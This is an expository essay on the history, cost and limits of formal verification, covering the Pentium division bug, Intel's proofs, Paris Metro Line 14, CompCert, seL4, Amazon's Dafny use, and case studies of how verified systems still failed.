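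Type systems are the most widespread of these methods. A programmer declares what kind of value each variable may hold, and the compiler checks that the program never breaks these rules. This check covers every run of the program, but it proves only a simple property. If q is declared as a whole number in Hoare's division program, the compiler will reject an instruction that stores a name in it. But it will accept q := q + 2 in place of q := q + 1, even though the quotient will then be wrong.

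Static analysis looks for particular kinds of error in a program's text without running it. One method tracks the range of each variable instead of its exact value. Suppose x is between 1 and 10, y is 11 − x, and the program divides by x + y − 5, which is always 6. An analyser that tracks only ranges records that x and y are each between 1 and 10, so it calculates that the divisor is between −3 and 15 and warns of a division by zero that cannot happen. Some analysers are designed to avoid such false alarms, and they miss some real errors as a result. Harrison (2011), in *Formal Methods at Intel*, counted Airbus A380 flight electronics and Microsoft's SLAM tool among the successes of methods that simplify a program or check only limited properties.

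A model checker explores every state that a design can reach and tests whether each obeys a rule. Harrison's example is a computer whose processors each keep copies of data in a private store, or cache. Each copy is marked modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. If one cache has a modified or exclusive copy, the copies in all the others must be invalid, or two processors might use different values for the same data. Two caches have 16 combinations of states. Eight of these break the rule, and the model checker determines whether the design can reach any of them.

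Ten caches have more than a million combinations, even without counting the messages between them. Harrison said that for a complicated system, the method may be practical only for about three caches. A successful check of three does not prove that four will work. Engineers also simplify the model, for example by leaving out the data and keeping only the state of each copy.

### The Pentium's missing table entries

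An expensive flaw in its Pentium processor, released in 1993, gave Intel a reason to go further. The chip occasionally gave wrong answers when it divided numbers with fractional parts. It worked out the quotient one digit at a time, using the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At each step it looked up a digit in a table, subtracted that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and multiplied the result by four. It did not matter if a digit was slightly too large, because a negative digit could correct it at the next step, just as 29 can be written as 3 tens minus 1.

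The table had 2,048 entries, and five that should have contained 2 contained 0. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, works through what happens when the divisor is just below 1.125 and the remainder is close to 3. With rounded numbers, the step looks like this:

| Step | Correct entry | Missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the digit | 2 | 0 |
| Subtract the digit times 1.125 | 3 − 2.25 = 0.75 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
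| Multiply by 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Remainder the chip uses next | 3 | −4 |

The chip could only represent remainders from −8 to just under 8, so 12 wrapped round to −4 and the chip could not recover.

About one random division in 9 billion went wrong on Intel's Pentium processor. Intel's testers found the fault in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected later chips. In October the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed wrong answers in his research on prime numbers and told others. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which made a rival processor, suggested that customers might encounter it every few days, and stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

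Accounts of the cause differ. Intel blamed a script that left out entries when it copied the table. Ken Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) and concluded that somebody had made a mathematical mistake about the table's upper boundary. Robert Colwell, the architect of a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk the table after a faulty proof convinced them this was safe. Shirriff doubts this story because Colwell thought the table came from the previous processor, which had no such table.

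Pratt warned that people who have checked a proof by hand may see little need for a machine to check it, though nobody has established that this happened at Intel. He also explained that careful testing could miss the fault, because testers who believe a chip can never reach certain table entries will not write tests for them. Random tests would have had a better chance of finding it, since a finished Pentium that did nothing but divide would make an error about every 75 minutes.

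### Proofs at the chip makers

Harrison wrote that the bug considerably increased investment in formal verification. Intel's main method for circuits extends the one Pygott used on VIPER, which marks some inputs as unknown. Engineers can also give an input a variable that stands for both 0 and 1. The simulator then calculates the output as a formula, so a single test covers every combination of inputs to an AND gate.

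Verifying division and square roots required a more expressive logic, so Harrison used HOL Light, a proof assistant, to prove many of Intel's later algorithms correct. He also proved limits on the errors in functions such as sine. Researchers did similar work on AMD and IBM processors.

Harrison, in *Floating-point verification*, gave three reasons why formal verification was common in hardware but rare in software:

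- Hardware designers divide their work into cleaner modules.
- Computers can do more of the proofs automatically.
- A company often cannot patch a chip after selling it, and may have to replace it.

Chip makers also had a widely accepted industry standard that specified most of this arithmetic, whereas few software developers started with a specification as clear.

### Did proofs fail, or did too few people want them?

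Hoare's survey supports much of what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis recommended in 1979. Programmers had made software dependable with reviews, tests and safety margins, as other engineers do, and few had felt the lack of proofs.

Part of the reason is that software companies could tolerate mistakes. Harrison (2003), in *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods*, noted that makers can usually fix a bug in a later version, work around it or change the manual. Their customers also bore much of the cost. A study for an American government institute estimated that software errors cost the country $59.5 billion a year and that users bore more than half of this, CBS News reported in *Software Bugs Can Be Lethal*. Hoare had observed that error rates fall dramatically when the people who make the errors have to pay for them. Intel invested in proofs after paying for its own errors. It also made errors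 cheaper to fix, since its next processor, the Pentium Pro, could load corrections to some of its internal instructions when the computer started.

Low demand only partly explains why software developers did without proofs, because errors cost software companies money too. Programmers told Hoare that they spent nearly half their time correcting errors, so a cheap way to prove programs correct would have found buyers. The critics were right that proofs of ordinary software were too expensive, and the advantages Harrison listed for hardware help explain why proofs cost chip makers less.

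The chip makers' experience counts against the critics' claim that a proof cannot raise anyone's confidence in a product. Harrison reported that the machine-checked proofs gave much more assurance than earlier proofs by hand. While working on one of them, he and his colleagues noticed that a published theorem assumed more than it needed to, which led to faster ways of dividing. De Millo and colleagues had thought such proofs would contain nothing a reader could use.

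Harrison did many of these proofs himself, so the critics' 1979 complaint that only people who did verification recommended it applies to him. Intel's spending is better evidence, because the company had to weigh the cost of proofs against that of another recall. By 2009 its engineers were reporting that they had replaced testing with formal verification for the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out calculations.

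## What has been verified since, and at what cost?

When De Millo, Lipton and Perlis published their case against program proofs, attempts to verify operating systems were going badly. A group at UCLA spent five person-years on Secure Unix. They finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs about the code, and simplifying the system for the proofs made it about ten times slower, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. The first completed proof of an operating system's code came in 1989 and covered an idealised kernel of 320 lines.

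Since then people have verified several systems that customers rely on. The best known include trains in Paris, a compiler for flight software, an operating-system kernel and part of Amazon's cloud.

### The driverless trains of Paris

The driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro opened in 1998. Matra Transport International wrote its control software for RATP, which runs the Metro. According to a timeline in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017), RATP had taken up formal methods when computers first appeared in its safety equipment.

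Matra used the B method, in which programmers do the proofs while they write the software. They start with an abstract model of what the software must do, including rules it must never break. One rule might be that two trains never have permission to enter the same stretch of track. The programmers then add detail in stages, until the model is close enough to a program for a tool to translate it into the programming language Ada. At each stage, a tool generates a list of formulas, much like the verification conditions for Hoare's division program. If they are all true, the new stage does nothing that the previous one forbids.

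The model for Line 14 had about 110,000 lines, which became 86,000 lines of Ada, about twenty times the size of the largest program that Boyer and Moore could cite in the mid-1980s.

The best figures for the effort such work takes come from later B projects, though they are second-hand, from *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. On New York's Canarsie subway line, four people spent seven months writing the requirements in formal terms. Three other tasks each took three people three months: turning the requirements into Ada, doing the proofs that the computer could not find by itself, and testing. The manual proofs therefore took only about a sixth of the 55 person-months, while working out exactly what the software should do took half.

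The same post describes a project that produced 158,000 lines of Ada and 43,610 formulas to prove. The computer proved all but 3.3% of them, and people proved the remaining 1,440 or so in 4.6 person-months, or about fifteen per person per working day. De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would want to read tens of thousands of such formulas, but hardly anybody had to read them because the computer proved most of them.

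Every verified system has a trusted base, which is everything it relies on that nobody has proved. For Line 14 this includes the tools that check the formulas and translate the model, the Ada compiler, the hardware, and the assumption that the abstract model describes a safe railway. The software runs on a "vital coded processor", which attaches check codes to the data so that many faults in the hardware or the compiled program show up while the trains are running. Matra kept this safeguard even though it had the proofs, whereas the critics had warned that designers who trusted a proof would remove such safeguards.

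The proofs cover only the safety-critical software. RATP extended the line in 2024, and CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims that the control software still keeps it safe. CLEARSY sells the main tool for the B method, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. The company describes the software as "initially developed" with B, which leaves unclear how programmers made the later changes.

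### CompCert and the gap between program and machine code

Hoare had thought that people might one day verify compilers too. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues verified most of CompCert, a compiler for the C language. They wrote it largely in the proof assistant Rocq and first released it in 2008.

CompCert's theorem is that the assembly code the compiler produces behaves as the C program specifies. If somebody writes a division program in C and proves that it gives the right quotient and remainder, the theorem guarantees that the assembly code does too. With an ordinary compiler, they would have to trust that the translation had not introduced a mistake.

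Proving the whole translation correct in one step would be very hard, so CompCert translates the program in 16 passes, through ten intermediate languages. Each language has a mathematical definition, and each pass has a proof that it preserves the program's behaviour. One pass might replace 2 + 3 by 5, and its proof has to show that such replacements never change what any program does. Together, the 16 proofs show that the whole translation preserves behaviour.

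Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the size of an early version by part:

| Part of CompCert | Lines of Rocq |
|---|---|
| The compiler itself | 6,000 |
| Definitions of the languages | 4,000 |
| Proof of correctness | 32,000 |
| **Total** | **42,000** |

The total has since grown to roughly 100,000 lines, for an effort of about six person-years.

The theorem does not cover every step from C text to machine code. CompCert's developers explain that they have verified only some pieces of the first part, such as a parser. This part reads the C text and simplifies it, and users can print the simplified program and inspect it. After compiling, CompCert passes its output to an ordinary assembler and linker, which nobody has verified. The guarantee also lapses if programmers combine the output with libraries from another compiler, which CompCert allows. The trusted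 base also includes Rocq and the definitions of C and of each processor's instructions.

In the developers' own tests, programs ran 10% to 20% slower than when compiled with version 4 of GCC, a popular free compiler, depending on GCC's optimization level.

The German company AbsInt has sold CompCert since 2014. In March 2026 CompCert's developers announced that it had qualified for use on a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. They called the qualification "a huge effort" and said that makers of critical flight software could now, for the first time, count the use of a compiler as part of the evidence that regulators require. The theorem had been available for 18 years by then, so a proof evidently did not remove the regulators' other requirements.

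### seL4 and refinement

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a mistake in it can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel is a kernel that contains as little as possible. It shares out memory and processor time and passes messages between programs, while file systems and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

A team in Australia designed the seL4 microkernel so that they could verify it. They marked each missing step in the proof with the placeholder "sorry". They removed the last one on 29 July 2009, a date the seL4 Foundation now celebrates every year.

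The central theorem is that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The team proved it by refinement, which means connecting a simple description to a more detailed one and proving that the detailed one never does anything the simple one forbids. Here is a simplified example. Three tasks share a processor. Task A is waiting for someone to press a key, while B and C are ready to run, and the kernel has to choose the next task:

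| Level | What it says about the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Choose any task that is ready | B or C |
| Executable specification | Choose the first ready task in the queue | B |
| C code | Follow the memory addresses from one task's record to the next until one is ready | The address of B's record |

To connect two levels, the prover first defines which of their states correspond. A chain of records in memory might correspond to the queue A, B, C. The prover then shows two things:

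1. The two levels start in corresponding states.
2. If state s of the simple description corresponds to state t of the detailed one, and the detailed one can move from t to t′, then the simple one can move from s to some s′ that corresponds to t′.

The two therefore match for any number of moves. Selecting B is permitted at the top level, so the code passes. If the code selected A, the top level would have no matching move, and the proof would fail.

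Refinement saves work later, because any property proved in Hoare logic about the abstract specification also holds for the C code. The team used this to prove integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data without permission. The proof took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of their estimate for proving integrity directly on the code.

Confidentiality, meaning that a program cannot read data without permission, was harder. Suppose the code runs task B next when a secret bit is 0 and task C when it is 1. The abstract specification allows either task, so the refinement proof succeeds, but anyone who sees which task runs next learns the secret. The team had to rewrite the abstract specification so that it no longer allowed such choices. This took 18.5 person-months, nearly as much work as the confidentiality proofs.

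The kernel's design also made the proof easier. The kernel checks each call's arguments and permissions before changing anything, so it never has to undo a half-finished operation. It also ignores interrupts except at a few chosen points. Otherwise, the proof would have had to cover an interruption after nearly every instruction.

### Which seL4 is verified?

The list in seL4's *Verified Configurations* gives the kind of detail that Avra Cohn had wanted from anyone who called a chip verified. It covers nine versions of the kernel. The proofs differ a good deal from one processor to another:

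| Version | Finished proofs |
|---|---|
| 32-bit ARM, on one particular board | C code meets the specification; integrity; confidentiality; machine code matches the C code; correct setup of the programs on top |
| 64-bit RISC-V | C code meets the specification; integrity; confidentiality |
| 64-bit ARM | C code meets the specification |
| 64-bit x86 | C code meets the specification, except for a faster route for common messages |
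| Two real-time versions | Executable specification only |

The machine-code proof removes the compiler from the trusted base, but in a different way from CompCert. The team compiled seL4 with GCC, an unverified compiler, and then proved that this particular output matched the C code.

None of the verified versions includes the kernel's startup code or the hardware feature that controls which memory a device can reach. The other main assumptions are those Paulson listed about assembly code and hardware. Heiser (2026) adds in *seL4* that the proofs cover only one processor core at a time and cannot rule out a program learning secrets from how long operations take.

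Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, says its uses include national security systems, an aircraft communication system from the company MEP, and electric cars that NIO has sold since 2024. He admits that seL4 is hard to use because it has no file system, network support or drivers. Most successful users either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates from their university.

### What seL4 cost

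The first verified version had 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered about 7,500. The proof had 200,000 lines, which would make a stack of paper half a metre high, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. By 2026 it had grown to well over a million lines, partly because the group had added processors and security properties. Klein and colleagues broke down the original effort as follows:

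| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools and libraries for proofs | 9 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| **Total** | **22.7** |

About 80% of the effort on the eight-year proof went into invariants, which here are statements that every kernel operation must preserve. The invariant was also the hard part of Hoare's small division proof.

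The total comes to $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software that meets a high security standard without such a proof. They also estimated that a team reusing the tools could build and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years, twice what a standard formula predicts for the kernel without verification.

Comparing the project with the formula's estimate makes verification look less laborious than it was, because the formula gives four person-years for the kernel and the team built it in 2.2. The original project took ten times as much effort as building the kernel alone. A repeat, estimated at eight person-years, would take between three and four times as much effort as the kernel, though nobody had tested that estimate by doing one.

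AI agents may change these figures. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used agents to verify xv6, including its use of multiple cores, in 102 days, even though xv6 was not designed for verification. Their theorem does not cover confidentiality.

### The cost of changing verified code

De Millo and colleagues had seen no reason to believe that verifying a changed program would be "any easier than verifying the original the first time around", in a passage that Donaldson quotes alongside seL4's record. The seL4 team kept the proofs up to date as the kernel changed, and recorded what some of the changes cost:

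| Change to seL4 | Time to write it | Time to update the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Small local speed-up | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that runs several existing calls as one | 1 day | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Not reported | About 1 person-year |

All of these took less work than the original proof. Whenever somebody changed the code, Isabelle automatically rechecked the whole proof and showed which parts had failed. The team could leave the rest alone, much as Maurer had predicted in 1979.

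The proof effort a change required was not proportional to its size. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces altered 12% of the existing design and added another 37%, and the new proofs took 32% as much time as the team had already spent. Adding reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. A capability is a token that gives a program permission to use something, and a program can use a reply capability only once, to answer a message. The kernel had to create and delete these tokens in the middle of other operations. This broke several invariants about capabilities, and the team had to prove their replacements for the whole kernel.

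So the critics were reasonable to worry about changes that broke an important invariant. Even the small changes took longer to prove than to write. *QED at Large* (2020) quotes a 2013 review in which two of seL4's developers called its verification "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel". Programmers tried out changes in a separate copy and moved them into the main version only after talking to the people doing the proofs.

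seL4's developers have kept changing it. The March 2026 release (seL4, 2026) altered the kernel enough that some existing programs may need changes to run on it. CompCert has also changed a great deal, with versions for RISC-V in 2017 and 64-bit ARM in 2019. Its developers once revised its memory model, which required changing specifications as well as proofs.

Other projects found it harder to keep up. A German project called Verisoft XT tried to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one machine, but gave up and demonstrated its methods on a small, idealised version. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) reports that researchers verifying a microkernel in the same project began by copying every change from the product into the version they were verifying, which left them less time for the proofs. The alternative was to freeze one version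 and adapt all the proofs to the current product at the end, but until then they would have been proving things about outdated software.

### Amazon's authorisation engine

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has verified the engine that decides whether a user is authorized to do what they request. AWS uses Dafny heavily. Dafny's automatic solver should make verified code easier to change, because nobody has to repair the proof by hand, but in practice programmers have run into a different problem, which Donaldson calls instability.

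Many formulas are claims about every number or every list. The solver cannot try them all, so it selects which cases to check, partly based on how the formula is written. Renaming a variable or reordering two statements can change that selection even when the program's meaning stays the same. The solver may then run out of time, and Dafny will reject a correct program that it accepted before. A failed attempt also gives the programmer little idea of what to change.

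AWS has reported that code in its production projects stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. The problem worsened as the authorisation engine grew, and eventually delayed new versions. AWS has since published advice on writing Dafny programs to make this less likely.

Proof assistants have a milder form of the problem. Rocq generates names for the assumptions in a proof, and later steps may use those names. A small change to a theorem can alter the names and break those steps, though a person can usually see why.

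### How much software has anyone verified?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of software has such proofs, but comparing sizes gives some idea. Line 14, the compiler part of CompCert and the original seL4 total about 100,000 lines of code, while Heiser puts a single mainstream operating system at tens of millions. Donaldson, who worked on formal methods for twelve years before turning to testing, calls seL4 and CompCert "islands of success".

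Proofs of large systems take so much work partly because the effort grows faster than the system. Studies of seL4 and other large proofs suggest that it grows with the square of the length of the specification. The proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, so a kernel with a specification ten times as long would need a hundred times as much, or 1,100 person-years. If it could be split into ten equal parts and each verified separately, the total would be only 110 person-years. Heiser warns that this estimate is very optimistic, because the parts would need extra specifications for how they fit together. He also says that seL4 could not be split this way, because its functions depend too much on one another.

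A failure in any of the successful projects could kill people or expose the secrets of many customers, so somebody was willing to pay for verification. Most also had fairly stable requirements. The C language changes slowly, and a microkernel offers only a few basic services, so the same proof serves many users. According to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on the LionsOS operating system, a cost like seL4's may be justified for a stable foundation but is too high for most systems. The French railways' payroll, with its thousands of changing pay rates, would have been a much worse candidate for verification.

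Small size mattered for CompCert and seL4, where people had to guide the proofs, but it mattered less for the railway software. One of the two computers on the airport shuttle at Roissy, near Paris, runs more than 186,000 lines of safety-critical code, according to CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms*. Programmers wrote that code in a restricted style so that a computer could do nearly all the proofs.

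LionsOS is an attempt to get past the limit on the size of systems that can be verified. It consists of many small programs running on the seL4 kernel, which isolates them so that people can verify each one separately. Its driver for one network device has 569 lines of code, while the Linux equivalent has 4,775. Heiser expects the verification to finish in 2027.

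## How have verified systems failed?

In his 1989 draft, McCarthy named five places where a verified program could still go wrong: the machine, the description of the machine, the compiler, the proof checker and the specification. Researchers have since reported failures in all five. McCarthy's list omits the unverified code that connects a verified program to its surroundings, where researchers have also found many bugs.

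### The machine and its description

McCarthy thought people would be much better off if programs failed mainly because machines broke. He was presumably thinking of parts that break by chance, but an attacker can also cause faults on purpose. In a row-hammer attack, a program reads the same part of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring parts. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point out that proofs about software usually assume a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. An attack like this could produce the stray bit that made Hoare's division program answer 2, remainder 3. Failure rates measured in ordinary use don't show how often an attacker can make memory fail.

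A verified system can also fail because the proof's description of the machine leaves something out, even when the machine works as its makers intended. In November 2012, Murray and his colleagues finished seL4's confidentiality proof, which covers leaks through stored data. They warned that the proof might miss a leak if somebody moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never read. Within a month of that warning, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the type of processor for which they had already verified seL4.

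The processor had a small piece of internal state that helps programs take turns with shared data. The kernel did not clear it when switching between programs, so one program could conceivably set it and the next could detect the change. The model left this state out because the kernel never used it. Researchers then looked for anything else the kernel ought to clear, using a more detailed model that others had compared with real chips.

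The Spectre attack, which became public in January 2018 along with a related attack called Meltdown, affected far more machines. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate it with a program that reads entry i of a list only if i is smaller than the length of the list. Suppose the list has 10 entries and i is 50. According to the program text, the program reads nothing. But many processors save time by guessing how a test will turn out, so the chip may read whatever is stored at position 50 before finishing the test. It then discards the result, but the read has already changed the processor's cache of recently used data. An attacker can learn what is in the cache by timing later reads, and may be able to work out secret data from it.

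Before 2018, someone could have proved that a given program affects only the parts of the cache that belong to its own variables. The theorem would still be true of the model of the chip, but it is false of many real chips. Spectre did not refute the seL4 theorems, because they did not cover what a program can learn from timing. But a customer who had heard that seL4 keeps data confidential might not have known that the proofs excluded timing.

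### Random tests of CompCert

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports a three-year search for bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert. The researchers used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, each of which ended by printing a number calculated from its variables. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one number differed from the rest, the compiler used for that run probably had a bug.

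Comparing compilers' outputs works only if every test program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose effect is undefined, and another 52 where the compiler may choose between several effects. Csmith therefore had to generate programs that avoided undefined operations and whose results did not depend on the compiler's choices.

The researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another free compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and translated others wrongly without warning.

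CompCert mistranslated the test −1 ≤ (1 && x). The expression in brackets is 0 if x is 0, and 1 otherwise, so the test should always succeed, but it failed. The compiler had evidently treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295 on a 32-bit machine. This bug and five others were in the unverified first part of the compiler. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to cover more of that part.

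Two more bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field that can go no lower than −32,768. The proof allowed this because the description omitted this limit. The developers had assumed that the assembler would reject such numbers, and it did.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle section of CompCert, which rearranges programs to make them faster. They found bugs in that section of all the other compilers. In GCC, it contained 49 of the 79 bugs they found. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation, despite about six years of processor time.

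Csmith was designed to test this middle section, so the result is strong evidence for the proofs. But its programs did not use strings, recursion or numbers with fractional parts, so it could not find mistakes involving those. CompCert's simplicity is probably not the main explanation for the result. CompCert lacked some features of C, which left fewer chances for mistakes, but TCC, another simple compiler that does very little rearranging, was much buggier than GCC and LLVM.

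### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, all with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one breaks. They follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying in agreement even when computers crash or messages go missing. Protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly.

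The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, partly with a tool that lost, repeated and reordered messages. They found 16 bugs:

| System | Connecting code | Specification | Verification tools | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11** | **2** | **3** | **0** |

The connecting code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, passes messages and data between the verified program and the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs could make servers crash or hang.

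Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its programmers sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. In one test, a user stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second user read the request and stored a reply. The network then delivered the "NA" message again, which changed "Request" back to "NA". A third user could see the reply but not the request, although Chapar was supposed to guarantee that nobody sees an effect without its cause.

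Some of the other mistakes were elementary. Verdi regularly saved a copy of its data to disk, but it erased the old copy before the new one was safely stored, so a server crash in between would lose the data.

One crash did start in verified code. When a Verdi server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, another server had to list the requests it had missed. The function that built the list called itself once for every entry and ran out of memory. The proof covered the function's output but not its memory use.

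IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems, and its connecting code had no bugs that the researchers could find.

### A checker that approved everything

IronFleet's problem was in its tools. Its build program ran the verifier on each file and read the verifier's messages. If the prover inside the verifier crashed, the verifier first reported that it had found no errors and then reported the crash. The build program stopped reading after the first message and approved the file, even if the file contained a false claim.

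The prover supplied with IronFleet crashed because it was built for 64-bit machines but came with 32-bit libraries. A programmer could have mistaken the crash for a successful check and believed that a program was verified when nothing had checked it.

To guard against faulty verifiers, McCarthy recommended that people put a lot of work into checking the verifier, since it is a single program, and then use it to check proofs that it meets its own specifications. He admitted that this was not conclusive, but thought bugs were unlikely to make a verifier wrongly confirm its own correctness. However, IronFleet's build program would have approved any claim, including a false one about itself.

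This fault did not involve logic, unlike the Lean kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof. Fonseca and colleagues traced all the serious tool bugs to code outside the part that reasons about proofs. Programmers can catch such bugs by giving the tools a program that should fail verification and checking that it does.

### Specifications that left something out

Suppose a user tells a server to add one to a counter, and the network delivers the message twice. The counter should still go up by only one. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer ignored repeated messages, and the altered program still passed verification.

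IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not understand the guarantee to cover repeated messages. They added a comment to the code to explain this. Whether or not the omission counts as a bug, programmers using IronFleet could easily have believed that the proof covered repeated messages.

The researchers then wrote a tool that looks for such gaps by disabling parts of a program at random. If the program still passes verification, the specification may not require the disabled part. The tool took an average of 18 attempts to find the gap in one IronFleet function and 8,015 in another.

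A more serious omission affected Wi-Fi. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to attack the handshake used by protected networks for the previous 14 years. In this handshake, a device and a router exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that this key stays secret, as Vanhoef (2017) noted in slides for the Wi-Fi Alliance.

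The device starts using the key when it receives the third message. The router resends that message if it gets no answer, because messages often go missing. If an attacker blocks the answer, the device receives the third message again, reinstalls the same key and restarts its count of the packets it has sent. The device encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream, a string of bits that depends on the key and the count, so the keystreams repeat once the count restarts.

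Here is what that means for two very short messages. Each encrypted bit is 1 if the message and the keystream differ at that point, and 0 if they agree:

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 1010 | 0011 |
| Keystream | 0110 | 0110 |
| What the attacker receives | 1100 | 0101 |

An attacker who can guess that the first message is 1010 compares it with 1100 and gets the keystream, 0110. Comparing the keystream with 0101 reveals the second message. Real packets often contain predictable text, so the attack is practical.

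The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem is still true. Researchers had also proved the encryption method secure. But *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, another set of Vanhoef's slides, points out that nobody had proved the handshake and the encryption secure in combination, and that the proofs did not model messages that the router sends again. Encryption of this kind is safe only if a device never repeats a count with the same key. Under Hoare's rule of composition, the handshake proof would have had to establish this condition, which the encryption proof assumed, but it did not.

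The flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard, so even a program that followed the standard perfectly was likely to be vulnerable. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, a later study, describes its model as the first detailed enough to detect the attack. It puts the standard at more than 3,000 pages, which helps explain why earlier researchers had simplified it. Before this study, nobody had given a formal argument that the repairs to the standard worked either.

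### Fine print and side effects

Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. A proof of security may be no help if one of its assumptions is false, just as a policy may not pay out if its holder has overlooked a condition. In February 2018, Google listed more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project explained on its own website why the proofs did not guarantee this.

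Even experts can find it hard to understand exactly what a proof guarantees. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher on formal methods, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it, which is longer than a customer is likely to spend.

Verification can also have side effects, because programmers may change the code to make a proof possible or restrict how people use the system so that the proof's assumptions hold. For example, seL4's proof about information leaks requires operators to turn off device interrupts, which signal that a device needs attention, so programs have to check the devices repeatedly instead. An operator who needs interrupts, and cares only about keeping programs out of each other's memory, cannot rely on the theorem. A weaker theorem might cover this case, but nobody had proved one.

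Dowling and Paterson added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private connections, so that they could analyse its two phases separately by standard methods. Their proof therefore applied only to the modified protocol, which nobody used, and did not show whether the original was insecure or only harder to prove secure.

Murray and van Oorschot asked how many of the changes people make for the sake of a proof also stop real attacks, and how much a proof is worth when one of its assumptions fails. They had no measurements for either question. CompCert partly answers the second. Its unverified front end and its description of the PowerPC processor had faults, but Csmith still found no bugs in its verified middle section.

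They also quote the argument that a proof lets people concentrate their doubts on its assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues tested this idea by building a set of tests that skips the verified code and checks only its interfaces with unverified code, the specification, and the verification tools. The tests detected 13 of their 16 bugs, though they had designed the tests after finding those bugs.

### Were the verified parts better?

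For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues studied a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A single programming mistake can cause a failure in an unverified system, but a verified part can violate a proved property only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide the programmer's.

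The researchers did not claim that the bug counts were comparable. The unverified systems were large products with many users who reported problems, while the verified ones were prototypes with far fewer features. Even so, the researchers deliberately searched for bugs for more than eight months, so the prototypes' protocols are unlikely to have had many obvious ones.

In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones (2017) objected that the study compared the wrong things. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Neither study answers this. Yang and colleagues estimated that their bugs cost less than $1,000 each to find, or about $325,000 altogether, and this paid for improvements to several compilers. CompCert took about six person-years. It had fewer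 wrong translations, but nobody knows how good GCC's middle section would be after six more person-years of testing.

The comparison also shows that verifying a protocol addresses few of a system's bugs. About 70% of the bugs in the four unverified systems were in management tools and in the code that stores data on each machine. About 2% were in the protocols, though a protocol bug may do more harm than one in a management tool.

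A program can still have bugs after its design has been proved correct. Verdi's developers had proved properties of their code for a protocol called Raft, but most programmers who use Raft have only a formal specification of its core. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, reports bugs in programs that have only this specification. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in finding bugs, but it reasonably explains that programmers still make mistakes and wrong assumptions when they turn a specification into code.

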